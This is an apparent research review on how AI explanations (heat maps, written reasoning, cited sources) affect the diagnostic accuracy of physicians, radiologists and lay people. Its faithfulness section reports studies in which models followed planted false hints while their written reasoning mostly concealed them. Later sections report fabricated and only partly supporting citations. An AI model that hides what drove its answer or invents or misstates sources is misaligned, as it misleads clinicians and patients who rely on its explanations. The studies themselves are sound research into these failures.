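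Xu and colleagues suggest that text persuades because it takes little effort to use. Viewers have to work out how a heat map or a set of similar images relates to the diagnosis, while text states the connection. Reading that a border is irregular may also lead people to see an ambiguous border that way. Consistent with this account, text made lay people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy when the AI was wrong.

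The results may not apply to every written explanation. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have made GPT-4V's tone more confident, and they used its first attempts unedited. The written arguments were one-sided, and so were the similar images, since all three always shared the predicted diagnosis. A newer model that also listed the evidence against its diagnosis might have a different effect.

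### Physicians gained least from text

Working from a photograph with no history or examination, physicians gave the correct disease as their first diagnosis only 11.5% of the time. They included it among their three diagnoses 16.1% of the time. With the AI these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 points. The gains for each display, after adjustment for differences between the physicians, were:

| Display | First diagnosis correct | Correct disease among the three |
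|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Text | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Zewe's MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with only a prediction. That is true of their first diagnoses, but they did best with heat maps when all three diagnoses count. On first diagnoses, text was 8.1 points behind prediction alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 20.7 points behind to 4.4 ahead. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that text helps physicians more than prediction alone, but it doesn't prove that text helps them less.

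Physicians' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy when they saw text. The correlation between the two was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This advantage persisted when the AI was wrong, whereas the other displays then made confidence a worse guide. It could be valuable in primary care, where a physician who is unsure of a diagnosis can refer the patient to a dermatologist. However, physicians whose confidence rises with their accuracy can still be too confident overall. Text increased their average confidence by 3.5 points, the most of any display, but improved their first diagnoses the least.

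### Did physicians resist the AI's errors?

Wrong predictions changed physicians' accuracy by at most about two points, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians were resilient and call medical expertise a "cognitive firewall" against bad advice. The conclusion is plausible, but these figures are weak evidence for it.

The main problem is that physicians started at only 11.5% accuracy, so they had little to lose. Lay people started at about 70% and lost 21 points with text, or roughly 30% of their correct answers. The same proportional loss would have lowered physicians' accuracy by only 3.5 points. The number of answers is also tiny. If the researchers divided the 153 physicians evenly, about 19 saw each display after answering alone. With two or three wrong predictions each, those 19 physicians would have had about five correct answers in total before seeing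 the display.

Accuracy also doesn't capture the most likely kind of overreliance in this task, in which a physician replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis. Suppose a physician first types psoriasis for a Lyme disease rash, then sees the AI's prediction of eczema and changes the answer to eczema. The physician has followed wrong advice, but both answers score zero. A better measure would be how often physicians' final diagnoses matched the AI's wrong ones.

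Physicians seem to have been reluctant to follow the AI. If they had copied its prediction every time, their first diagnosis would have been correct in about 79% of cases, but after seeing the prediction they were correct in 33%. People who reject much good advice will also reject some bad advice, even if they cannot tell the two apart.

Text explanations may have made physicians slightly more reluctant to follow the AI. Compared with prediction alone, text reduced their accuracy gain by 10.0 points when the AI was right and improved their accuracy by 2.8 points when it was wrong. Neither difference was significant. If real, these differences would reverse the result for lay people, because text would beat prediction alone only if the AI were right less than about 22% of the time, which is too low for any hospital to use.

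Comparing physicians with medical students is fairer than comparing them with lay people, because physicians and students had the same task. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were wrong on every image where the AI was wrong. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037), and it was also lower among participants who knew more about skin disease.

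But this definition also includes people who cannot diagnose the images. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time has about a 78% chance of getting two images wrong with no AI involved (0.885 × 0.885). More knowledgeable people would therefore look less deferential even if they followed the AI just as often. The same problem affects another of the study's findings, that deferential lay people had been less accurate on their own (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the rest). Weaker participants may rely on the AI more, or the difference may simply follow from the definition.

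### Seeing the advice first

Whether people answered alone first or saw the advice first made almost no difference to their final accuracy. After both rounds, lay people who had answered alone first were 0.5 points more accurate than those who had seen the advice first, while physicians who had done so were 2.0 points less accurate. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

Seeing the advice first raised the share of deferential participants by an average of 8.4 points among lay people. The largest increase, 19 points, was among physicians who saw text, but in groups of about 20 that is about four people. After adjustment the increase was 12 points and not significant (p = 0.15), and the definition of deference is doubtful for physicians. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, nevertheless presents the increase as a weak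 point in physicians' resistance to bad advice.

A physician who reads a fluent argument for eczema before looking closely at a rash may well find it harder to consider other diagnoses. The experiment is consistent with this concern but cannot confirm it. Xu and colleagues still recommend asking clinicians for their own diagnosis first, though that remedy needs separate evidence.

### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

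GPT-4V's text had no connection with the model it explained. Tirtha Chanda, who later led the work on CORA, had already tested written explanations that were much more likely to be faithful. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), 14 dermatologists marked established signs, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge, on 3,611 dermoscopic images of melanomas and moles. A model learned to detect these signs, and the system diagnosed melanoma whenever it found at least two that indicated melanoma. The signs it listed therefore determined the diagnosis, although nobody could see how the model recognised each one.

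The study had 116 clinicians diagnose images first alone, then with the system's predictions, and finally with the predictions, the signs, outlines showing where they were, and the system's confidence. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on melanomas and accuracy on moles, was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with predictions and 73.2% with explanations. The predictions clearly helped, but the extra 0.9 points with explanations could easily be chance (p = 0.34).

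When the explanations appeared, the average trust rating rose from about 6.7 to 6.95 on a scale from 1 to 10, or roughly 4%. The reported increase of 17.5%, which was statistically significant, is misleadingly large, probably because the researchers averaged percentage changes. If one rating doubles from 2 to 4 and another halves from 4 to 2, the average rating stays at 3, but the average of +100% and −50% is +25%.

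The clinicians' trust also barely varied with the confidence the system displayed, even though the researchers had adjusted that confidence to match how often the system was right. Clinicians gave an average trust rating of 6.95 to high-confidence predictions and 6.96 to low-confidence ones. Their trust depended far more on whether they agreed with the diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they did and 4.80 when they did not. When both the clinician and the system diagnosed melanoma, trust was also somewhat higher if the system listed the same signs that the clinician had marked earlier. Such agreement is reassuring, but it does not help when the clinician and the system make the same mistake.

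Clinicians agreed with the system slightly more often after seeing explanations (79.5% of images, up from 77.1%). On images where the system was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, but this increase was not significant. The system was right on 81% of its test images. If it did equally well on the clinicians' images, the explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by about 1.8 points when the system was right and lowered it by about 4.8 points when it was wrong. Explanations would then improve overall accuracy only if the system was right more than about 73% of the time (4.8 / 6.6). This break-even point is higher than the 58% for lay people reading GPT-4V's text, even though these explanations were more faithful and the readers were clinicians. Both estimates are too uncertain to rank the two kinds of text, but there is no sign that faithfulness made the clinicians better at rejecting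 errors.

Clinicians with more dermoscopy experience gained slightly more from the explanations. Those who rarely used dermoscopy did best with predictions alone and lost the most accuracy when explanations were added. They may not have known the signs well enough to judge whether the system had identified them correctly.

### A later study found an accuracy gain

The same group then ran a simpler experiment with an improved model, reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). They asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images, half of them melanomas, while a webcam or a wearable device tracked their eyes. The dermatologists first saw the images with the model's predictions alone. At least two weeks later they saw them again with explanations, without being told that the images were the same.

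The 76 dermatologists' balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Of these dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The gain was 3.2 percentage points in the webcam group and 2.3 in the smaller group with the wearable device, where it was not significant.

Chanda and colleagues offer several reasons for the better result. The new model was right on 86.5% of test images, up from 81%. Dermatologists only had to diagnose, whereas in the earlier study they also had to rate their trust and confidence. The screen showed only the model's highest-confidence explanation, not every sign it had detected. This last change seems especially promising, because it removes the signs most likely to be wrong and leaves less to read.

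The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found small gains, of 0.9 and 2.8 points, and only the larger one was statistically significant. It amounts to less than half an image out of 16 for each dermatologist. The dermatologists always saw the explanations second, so some of the gain could come from practice or from remembering the images. The researchers cite evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly, but that evidence comes from radiology. Showing the explanations first to half of the dermatologists would have separated the effect of the explanations from the effects of practice and memory.

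The eye-tracking results do not show how the explanations helped. Dermatologists' eyes stopped on more points when they disagreed with the model, both without explanations (19.6 points, compared with 14.2 when they agreed) and with them (22.7, compared with 16.7). They evidently examined disputed images more closely whether or not they had explanations. The small increase with explanations could be due to having more on the screen to look at. On images where the model was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between the two phases. The accuracy gain could therefore have come from accepting more correct predictions, as it did for the lay people, rather than from catching mistakes.

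If so, its value depends on the model staying accurate. The new model was only 77% accurate on images from a clinic absent from its training data. If the explanations had the same effect there as in the 2024 study, they would add only about 0.3 points to accuracy.

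## Step-by-step explanations from language models in radiology

In the dermatology experiment, GPT-4V wrote reasons for a diagnosis that another model had made. A language model can also make the diagnosis itself and write out its reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, published in April 2026, Philipp Spitzer and colleagues tested this kind of explanation on radiologists. The radiologists did better with it than with any other display in the study, but most of the improvement seems to have come from something other than the written explanations.

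### Three ways to present GPT-4's diagnosis

The researchers recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years' medical experience. Each one diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, typing the diagnosis in their own words. A control group of 24 worked without help. The others saw output from GPT-4, which the researchers had prompted in one of three ways:

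- A request simply to diagnose the patient produced a bare diagnosis (24 radiologists).
- A request to list and explain diagnoses produced five of them, the most likely first, each with a short reason (30 radiologists).
- A request to diagnose the patient and explain step by step produced one diagnosis with a detailed account of the findings behind it (23 radiologists).

Even the bare diagnosis averaged 63 words and sometimes restated findings from the case, so the experiment partly compared short explanations with long ones.

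Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the control group (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The bare diagnosis raised accuracy by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Accuracy with step-by-step reasoning was 7.2 points higher than with the bare diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points higher than with the list (3.2 to 16.3).

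Spitzer and colleagues concluded that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. *Medical diagnoses* (2026), a press release from LMU University Hospital in Munich, where several of the researchers work, adds that short answers can lead to misplaced confidence.

### Did the radiologists catch more errors?

The three prompts changed GPT-4's diagnoses as well as their presentation. One patient had liver tumours and an inflamed eye that had been blind for years. The step-by-step output correctly diagnosed melanoma that had spread from the eye, but the list of five diagnoses did not include melanoma. Radiologists who saw the list therefore received worse advice about this patient.

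| Display | Cases where the advice was right | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 15 of 20 (75%) | 89% | 72% |
| List of five (first diagnosis) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 75–88% | 20–37% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 (80%) | 92% | 70% |

The paper gives separate rates for right and wrong explanations. The table shows both rates for the list and a combined rate for each of the other two displays, based on counts calculated from the percentages and group sizes.

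Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 were more accurate than those who saw a bare diagnosis, but they overrode wrong advice no more often. Their advantage came from the cases where GPT-4 was right. Correct diagnoses that matched GPT-4's made up 340 of 460 answers (73.9%) in the step-by-step group and 320 of 480 (66.7%) in the bare-diagnosis group. This 7.2-point difference equals the whole gap in accuracy between the groups, so catching errors can explain little of it.

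Much of that gap probably reflects better advice. If the bare diagnosis had been right in 16 cases instead of 15, and radiologists had still followed correct advice 88.9% of the time, then 0.80 × 88.9% = 71.1% of their answers would have been correct and matched the advice. One extra correct case could therefore account for about 4.4 of the 7.2 points. The other 2.8 come from radiologists following correct advice 92% of the time instead of 89%, a difference that could be due to chance.

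The radiologists also don't seem to have checked the reasoning closely. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the step-by-step explanation was correct and 94.0% of the time if it was not. If they had been testing each step against their own knowledge, they should have been more hesitant when the explanation was flawed.

The rates in the table measure how often the radiologists agreed with the advice, but not how often it changed their minds. Nobody recorded the radiologists' judgments before they saw the advice, so RAIR and RSR can't be calculated.

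Only the list format showed a clear sign of automation bias. When the list's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still gave it 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so doctors stop thinking of others. That could explain the melanoma case, but in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list. The wrong diagnoses may also have been more plausible than those in the other formats. Metastatic carcinoma, the list's first suggestion for the woman with melanoma, is a reasonable guess for someone with tumours in several organs.

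### What the paper's adjustments leave open

Spitzer and colleagues deliberately kept the difference in accuracy between the formats because it would also occur in practice. They then adjusted for it in two ways.

The first adjustment was a regression that controlled for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. After this adjustment, the odds of a correct answer with step-by-step reasoning were still about 1.7 times those with the bare diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.5) and about 2.8 times those with the list. This is the best evidence that the format itself mattered. However, the formats also changed the quality of the explanations, so adjusting for quality may remove some of the effect or exaggerate it. The regression also combines all cases, so it doesn't show whether the benefit came from accepting correct advice or rejecting wrong advice.

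The other adjustment kept only the cases in which all three formats were right, or all three wrong, about both the diagnosis and the explanation. The percentages imply that 8 of the 20 cases qualified. On these, radiologists were right 95.8% of the time with the list, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% with the bare diagnosis and 77.6% without help. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. The researchers correctly object that this analysis discards the cases where GPT-4's help made the most difference, but those are also the cases where format and accuracy are hardest to separate. Accuracy this high also implies that the eight cases included very little wrong advice, so they provide almost no evidence about how well radiologists catch errors.

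In a further analysis that adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills, the paper reports the same result (7.0 points, p = 0.081) for two different comparisons, so it is unclear how much of an advantage step-by-step reasoning still had over the diagnosis alone. Adjusting for reading time and text length reduced its advantage from 7.2 points to 2.5. Length alone can't explain the main result, since the list was slightly longer than the step-by-step reasoning and helped least.

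The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a published quiz, so GPT-4 might have been trained on them. The researchers gave GPT-4 the beginnings of the case descriptions and asked it to continue them, but the results barely resembled the originals. This suggests that it had not memorised the wording, though it might still have learned which diagnosis went with which picture. Some radiologists in the control group also said they had used the internet, where the journal publishes the quiz.

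The experiment used a version of GPT-4 from February 2024. The journal article dates the experiment to November and December 2025, but *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Decisions* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2025) reported identical results in March 2025, so the experiment is probably older than the article says. A newer model might give equally accurate diagnoses in all three formats, which would make it much easier to isolate the effect of format.

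### Comparisons with equally accurate advice

An earlier experiment avoided the problem by using the same predictions for every format. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, showed chest X-rays to 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read them but were not specialist radiologists. Each person judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four formats: a suggested finding alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, or with both. The suggestions were right 70% of the time in every format. A model trained on sentences from radiology reports wrote the explanations.

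The four displays made no significant difference to accuracy when averaged over all the X-rays. But when the suggestion was wrong, people who saw only a written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw a heat map and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. The written explanations were most misleading when they contained mostly true statements. People were then about 10 points more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion than with no explanation.

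The participants nevertheless liked the written explanations best. They also thought the system with heat maps was less accurate than the one with text, although both gave advice of the same quality.

These explanations were short statements of findings rather than long chains of reasoning, and the readers were less experienced than Spitzer's radiologists. Still, the study is the better test of whether text helps clinicians catch errors, because the formats differed only in the explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment that Spitzer co-wrote, also held the accuracy of the advice constant, at 75%. Its 240 participants judged used-car prices, and explanations improved their accuracy by leading them to follow the advice more, not by helping them spot its mistakes.

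### Does the reasoning report what produced the answer?

A language model writes its text in order, with each word depending on the words before it, so written reasoning can shape the answer only if it comes first. In the melanoma case, GPT-4's step-by-step output named the diagnosis in its first sentence and then listed the findings it was "based on". The list looked like a chain of reasoning, but it justified a diagnosis the model had already given. One of the findings, headed "Pathological Confirmation", was that surgeons had removed the eye. They had done so partly to obtain tissue for a diagnosis, but the case description included no result.

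Newer reasoning models write at length before they answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) points out that users often don't see this text. They may instead see a summary by a smaller model, or only a label such as "analysing". A doctor who reads such a summary is reading one model's account of another model's reasoning, and even the original text might leave out some of that reasoning.

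Researchers test written reasoning by changing the question or the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. Randomising the model's weights, as they do to test heat maps, would not help because the model would stop producing sentences.

#### Planting a hint

In a hint test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option from the one it chose. If the model switches to that option, the hint almost certainly caused the switch, so a complete account of the model's reasoning should mention the hint.

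Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, did this with 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They used three leading models of 2025, which answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly without hints. The hint stated outright which option was correct. When it was false, the models usually followed it:

| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Mentioned the hint |
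|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 | Almost never |

Developers train models to use what people tell them, so it is not surprising that models follow an explicit hint. Their failure to mention the hint is more worrying. Suppose a doctor types "I think this is a pulmonary embolism" and the model agrees, citing the patient's fast pulse and chest pain. If the doctor's remark decided the answer, the reply is not an independent second opinion, though it looks like one. Mentioning the hint would at least warn the doctor, although Claude followed false hints about as often as the other two models.

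The researchers searched the explanations for words that referred to the hint, so they may have missed some subtle mentions. The results can also depend on how the hint is worded. *Lie to Me* (2026), a general study of reasoning models, used several kinds of hint, including the opinion of a Stanford professor and an answer supposedly taken from a stolen answer key. It notes that more explicit hints may influence models more and also be more likely to appear in their reasoning.

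Some older weaknesses seem to have faded. Earlier models could be swayed by examples in which the correct answer was always in the same position. When Afolabi and colleagues made option B the correct answer in every example, the models they tested wrongly chose B in only 1% to 2% of cases.

#### Removing the stated reasons

Afolabi and colleagues also asked each model to quote the part of the question that each step of its reasoning relied on. When they blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again, the answer changed only about 10% of the time.

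Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six models with 150 questions. In one question, a newborn had a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini chose the answer that fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited the baby's facial features and heart defect among its reasons. Its answer stayed the same without the facial features but changed without the heart defect. Across all the models and questions, removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time.

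Neither result proves that the other reasons were invented. If a patient has a fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray, the cough is a real reason to diagnose pneumonia, even though a good doctor would make the same diagnosis without knowing about it. Bolla and colleagues found that removing a concept changed 39.8% of wrong answers but only 21.2% of right ones, which they call a paradox. They suspect that models reach many right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. Redundant clues could also explain the difference, because easy questions tend to have several clues that support the same answer, so removing one should matter less.

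Wrong answers may also have changed more because they were already less stable. Models that gave different answers when asked the same question repeatedly scored as more faithful, perhaps because some of their answers would have changed even if nothing had been removed.

More important for clinicians, the study also found that two models gave the same answer 81% of the time on average but shared only 9% of the concepts they cited. Differences in wording may explain part of the low overlap. Even so, a second model's agreement on a diagnosis does not necessarily support the first model's reasons for it.

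#### Editing the reasoning

The results for medical images are more favourable. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal and Mahanta (2026) took the reasoning that two models had written about radiology images, changed one clinical detail, such as the side of the body or the size of a mass, and checked whether the answer changed to match. When they inserted the edited text as if the model had just written it, the answer followed the edit 73.5% of the time for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma. When they presented the same text as outside evidence, the figures fell to 33.3% and 55.9%. The same model can therefore look mostly faithful or mostly unfaithful, depending on how researchers insert the edit.

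The answers were least likely to follow changes between left and right. Confusing the two in radiology could lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side.

A model's answer can follow from its reasoning and still be of little use if the reasoning is not based on the image. *CheXthought* (2026), which introduces a collection of chest X-rays with experts' reasoning, reports a test in which several models were asked to interpret an X-ray step by step but were not given one. Every model described abnormalities every time. Yet *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) reports that full reasoning from its model made radiologists more confident and quicker to finish their reports.

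#### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests make written reasoning look worse than it is. No short text can describe everything that influenced a model, they argue, so reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. They tested small models on general-knowledge and science questions, and the hint test classed at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful. But when they replaced some of these explanations with three dots, the answer often changed, which showed that the model had been using the text.

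They also sampled many explanations for each question. When the hint came from a professor, one model had about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was hidden in formatting. Their distinction is sound, but it offers little reassurance to a doctor, who will usually read one explanation and cannot know whether another would have mentioned the deciding factor.

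*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that reading a model's explanation helps, on average, to predict what the model will do. However, about 7% of explanations from leading models were highly misleading, meaning that every model that used them to make a prediction got it wrong. For small models the figure was about 15%.

Medical evidence on faithfulness is still limited. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, an October 2026 review, identifies only one direct clinical test of faithfulness, by Afolabi and colleagues. The review found no clinical study that compared a model's written reasoning with its internal workings. It also argues that evaluators should score faithfulness separately from correctness, since a model can give a right answer and a complete set of reasons that played no part in reaching it.

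Lack and colleagues want developers and users to stop asking models for reasons, because fluent reasoning encourages people to defer to a system that may not work as described. This goes too far for radiology, where a sentence such as "there is a mass in the right orbit" is a claim about the patient that a radiologist can check on the scan, whether or not it influenced the model. But this helps only if the radiologist does check. In Spitzer's experiment, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were just as likely to follow a correct diagnosis when the reasoning was wrong as when it was right.

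## Cited sources as explanations in dermatology questions

A cited source lets a doctor check a model's claim about a disease or treatment against a text that the model did not write, much as a radiologist can check a sentence about a scan against the scan. In the CORA study, Chanda and colleagues made sure that doctors did this by requiring them to assess every source before giving a final answer.

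### How CORA finds and cites its sources

CORA's library contains 72 European clinical guidelines, a standard dermatology textbook and 7,936 published case reports. In the experiment with physicians, CORA searched only the guidelines and the textbook.

For each question, a language model plans the search and may split the question into two or three narrower ones. The search returns the 50 passages closest in meaning. If the same model judges these insufficient to answer the question, it identifies what is missing and searches again, up to three rounds in total. Another program ranks all the passages found, and the top ten go to a second language model, which is instructed to answer only from those passages and list the ones it used.

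That list is the model's own report of what it used. The researchers don't describe removing a cited passage to see whether the answer changed, so the citations may be no more faithful than the written reasoning in the previous section. A doctor can still check whether a passage supports the answer, but that doesn't show whether the model used it.

The model classified the search results as sufficient for only 2,207 of 4,855 exam questions (45%). The experiment used only those questions, so it shows how CORA performs when its library contains relevant evidence. Searching raised accuracy on these questions by only 1.4 percentage points for Llama 4, the model that answered in the experiment, and 0.3 for GPT-5. The gains were larger (10.9 and 3.4 points) on open-ended questions about case reports published after the models' training.

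### Gains and losses in 736 decisions

Forty-six physicians from 21 countries who worked in dermatology took part, 20 of them with at least ten years' experience after specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first chose an answer alone. Then they saw CORA's answer with up to five cited passages, and rated whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer, regardless of their own opinion of the answer. Finally, they kept or changed their own choice. The screen highlighted relevant sentences but hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook, so a famous title could not influence the ratings.

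Of 736 decisions, the physicians were right both times in 498 and wrong both times in 105. They changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Accuracy rose from 70.8% (521 decisions) to 82.6% (608 decisions). Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

In 171 decisions, the physician was initially wrong and CORA was right. The physicians switched to CORA's answer in 110 of these, so RAIR was 64.3%. In another 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of these, so RSR was 64.6%.

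Every physician answered alone first and then with CORA, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking about the question twice. But all 110 corrections came when CORA was right. In the 44 decisions where CORA was wrong and the physician's first answer was also wrong, no physician reached the right answer on the second attempt. Those questions were probably harder, and CORA's wrong advice probably made a correction less likely, but the pattern suggests that CORA's answers produced most of the improvement.

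In 17 of the 23 cases where physicians changed a right answer to a wrong one, they were following wrong advice from CORA. In the other six, CORA had agreed with the right answer and the physician changed it anyway, perhaps by accident. Physicians rejected right advice much more often, leaving 61 errors uncorrected. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have done better by copying its answers.

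### What the citations told the physicians

The published counts and percentages are enough to work out how the physicians did in each situation:

| Physician's view of the sources | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right before advice | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | Right | 522 | 401 (77%) | 490 (94%) |
| At least one supports the answer | Wrong | 46 | 23 (50%) | 8 (17%) |
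| None supports the answer | Right | 122 | 72 (59%) | 87 (71%) |
| None supports the answer | Wrong | 46 | 25 (54%) | 23 (50%) |

When CORA was right, physicians who saw support corrected 93 of 121 errors (a RAIR of 76.9%), while those who saw none corrected 17 of 50 (34.0%). When CORA was wrong, physicians who saw support kept 8 of 23 right answers (an RSR of 34.8%), while those who saw none kept 23 of 25 (92.0%).

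The physicians had good reason to consider whether the cited sources supported CORA's answers. Three physicians rated the sources for each of 192 questions, and Chanda and colleagues counted an answer as supported if at least two of them found support. CORA's answers were correct in 92.9% of supported cases (143 of 154) and 65.8% of unsupported ones (25 of 38). A textbook is more likely to contain a passage that supports a right answer than a wrong one, so a lack of support is a reason to doubt an answer.

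Eleven of the 24 wrong answers also appeared to have support. Across individual decisions, wrong advice appeared to have support in 46 of 92 cases. Checking the sources therefore gave no warning about half of the wrong advice, and it cast doubt on 19% of the right advice (122 of 644).

Chanda and colleagues think the physicians often mistook a source on the right subject for one that proved the answer. Suppose a question asks how to treat rosacea in a pregnant woman, and the system recommends doxycycline, citing a passage that says the drug works well for rosacea. The passage is true and relevant, so a hurried reader could easily count it as support. But it doesn't mention pregnancy, and doctors generally avoid giving doxycycline to pregnant women.

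Showing several sources makes this more likely, because one convincing passage is enough. The physicians accepted 60.6% of individual sources as supportive, but 80.2% of answers had at least one source they accepted. A stricter rule, such as requiring two supporting passages, might better separate right answers from wrong ones. The study's data are public, so other researchers could test this.

Following supported advice was still a sensible policy in this experiment. When only one of CORA and the physician was right at first, it was CORA in 121 of 144 decisions with apparent support (84%) and in 50 of 75 without support (67%). The physicians would therefore have gained overall by following unsupported advice too.

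How often an answer that seems supported is wrong depends on the system's accuracy. In the experiment, 8% of such answers were wrong. On the recent case reports, CORA with Llama 4 was right only 62% of the time. If physicians saw support for right and wrong answers there at the same rates as in the experiment, about 27% of the answers that seemed supported would be wrong.

### Did the citations cause the lost answers?

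The experiment can't establish that convincing citations made physicians give up right answers, because the researchers did not control which answers seemed to have support. The physicians judged that themselves after seeing CORA's answer. Readers could easily conclude otherwise from the study's title, which states that language models "lead to false reliance".

A physician who was unsure might have been persuaded by CORA's answer to switch and then read the passages generously, while one who was certain of her own answer might have read them more critically. Physicians were instructed to keep the two judgements separate and saw a reminder above every rating, but people can't always do that. Agreement between physicians about individual passages was only low to moderate, so the ratings depended partly on who was reading.

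The evidence on resistance is also limited. It comes from 48 decisions, only 23 of which involved apparent support. The 95% confidence intervals for RSR run from 17.2% to 52.6% with support and from 79.2% to 100% without it. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The intervals allow for repeated decisions by the same physician but not for repeated use of the same question, and one or two unusually persuasive wrong answers could explain several of the 15 losses.

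Some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct. Chanda and colleagues argue that no source could truly have supported an incorrect answer, but they relied on the official answers to the exam questions. If a guideline had changed since a question was written, a physician who followed the new guideline would have been marked wrong for a correct answer.

Nobody saw CORA's answers without citations, which is the biggest gap. The physicians abandoned 17 of 48 right answers after wrong advice, but they might have abandoned as many or more without sources. The citations may have increased false reliance where they looked convincing and reduced it where they did not, with little effect on the total. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose an experiment that would show right and wrong answers with sources that support the answer, only match its topic or contradict it, or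 with no sources.

They also cite an experiment in which citations raised people's trust in a model's answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. The experiment is better evidence that the mere presence of citations has an effect, but it measured how much non-experts said they trusted the answers, not medical decisions.

In ordinary use, doctors don't have to rate each source, so many sources will go unread. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants used the evidence less when they also had a written explanation, and most medical AI assistants provide both. A doctor who doesn't open the sources can't discover that none of them supports the answer. In the CORA study, physicians kept a right answer against wrong advice in 31 decisions, and in 23 of these they had found that no source supported the advice.

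### How often citations support the claims

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about health misinformation, lists three ways a citation can fail: the source may not exist, may not support the claim, or may be unsuitable for the decision at hand.

Invented sources are now uncommon but still occur. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, asked ChatGPT for references on 70 recommendations from orthopaedic guidelines. Of the 2,736 references it produced, 7.1% were fabricated, and only 49.3% had every detail right, including the title, authors and page numbers. The researchers counted any study missing from PubMed, the main index of medical research, as fabricated, so a few of these may have been real. ChatGPT could search the web during the test, but the researchers didn't control when it did.

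Support is harder to measure, because someone has to compare each claim with its source. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a 2025 audit, SourceCheckup, in which at least half of a model's medical responses were not fully supported by the web pages they cited. In their own, stricter test, they gave 14 models sections from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, asked 222 questions that could be answered from the guidelines, and told the models to back every claim with an exact quotation. Another model judged whether each quotation supported the whole claim, and its judgments agreed closely with those of two human raters.

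| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims the quotation fully supported | Claims with full support somewhere in the same sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Across all 14 models, quotations fully supported between 13% and 78% of the claims they were cited for. Most of the other quotations supported part of the claim. In one example, a model advised a woman to take low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation confirmed the drug, the dose and the purpose but not the starting week. A reader who saw that the quotation confirmed most of the advice could easily assume that it also confirmed the starting week.

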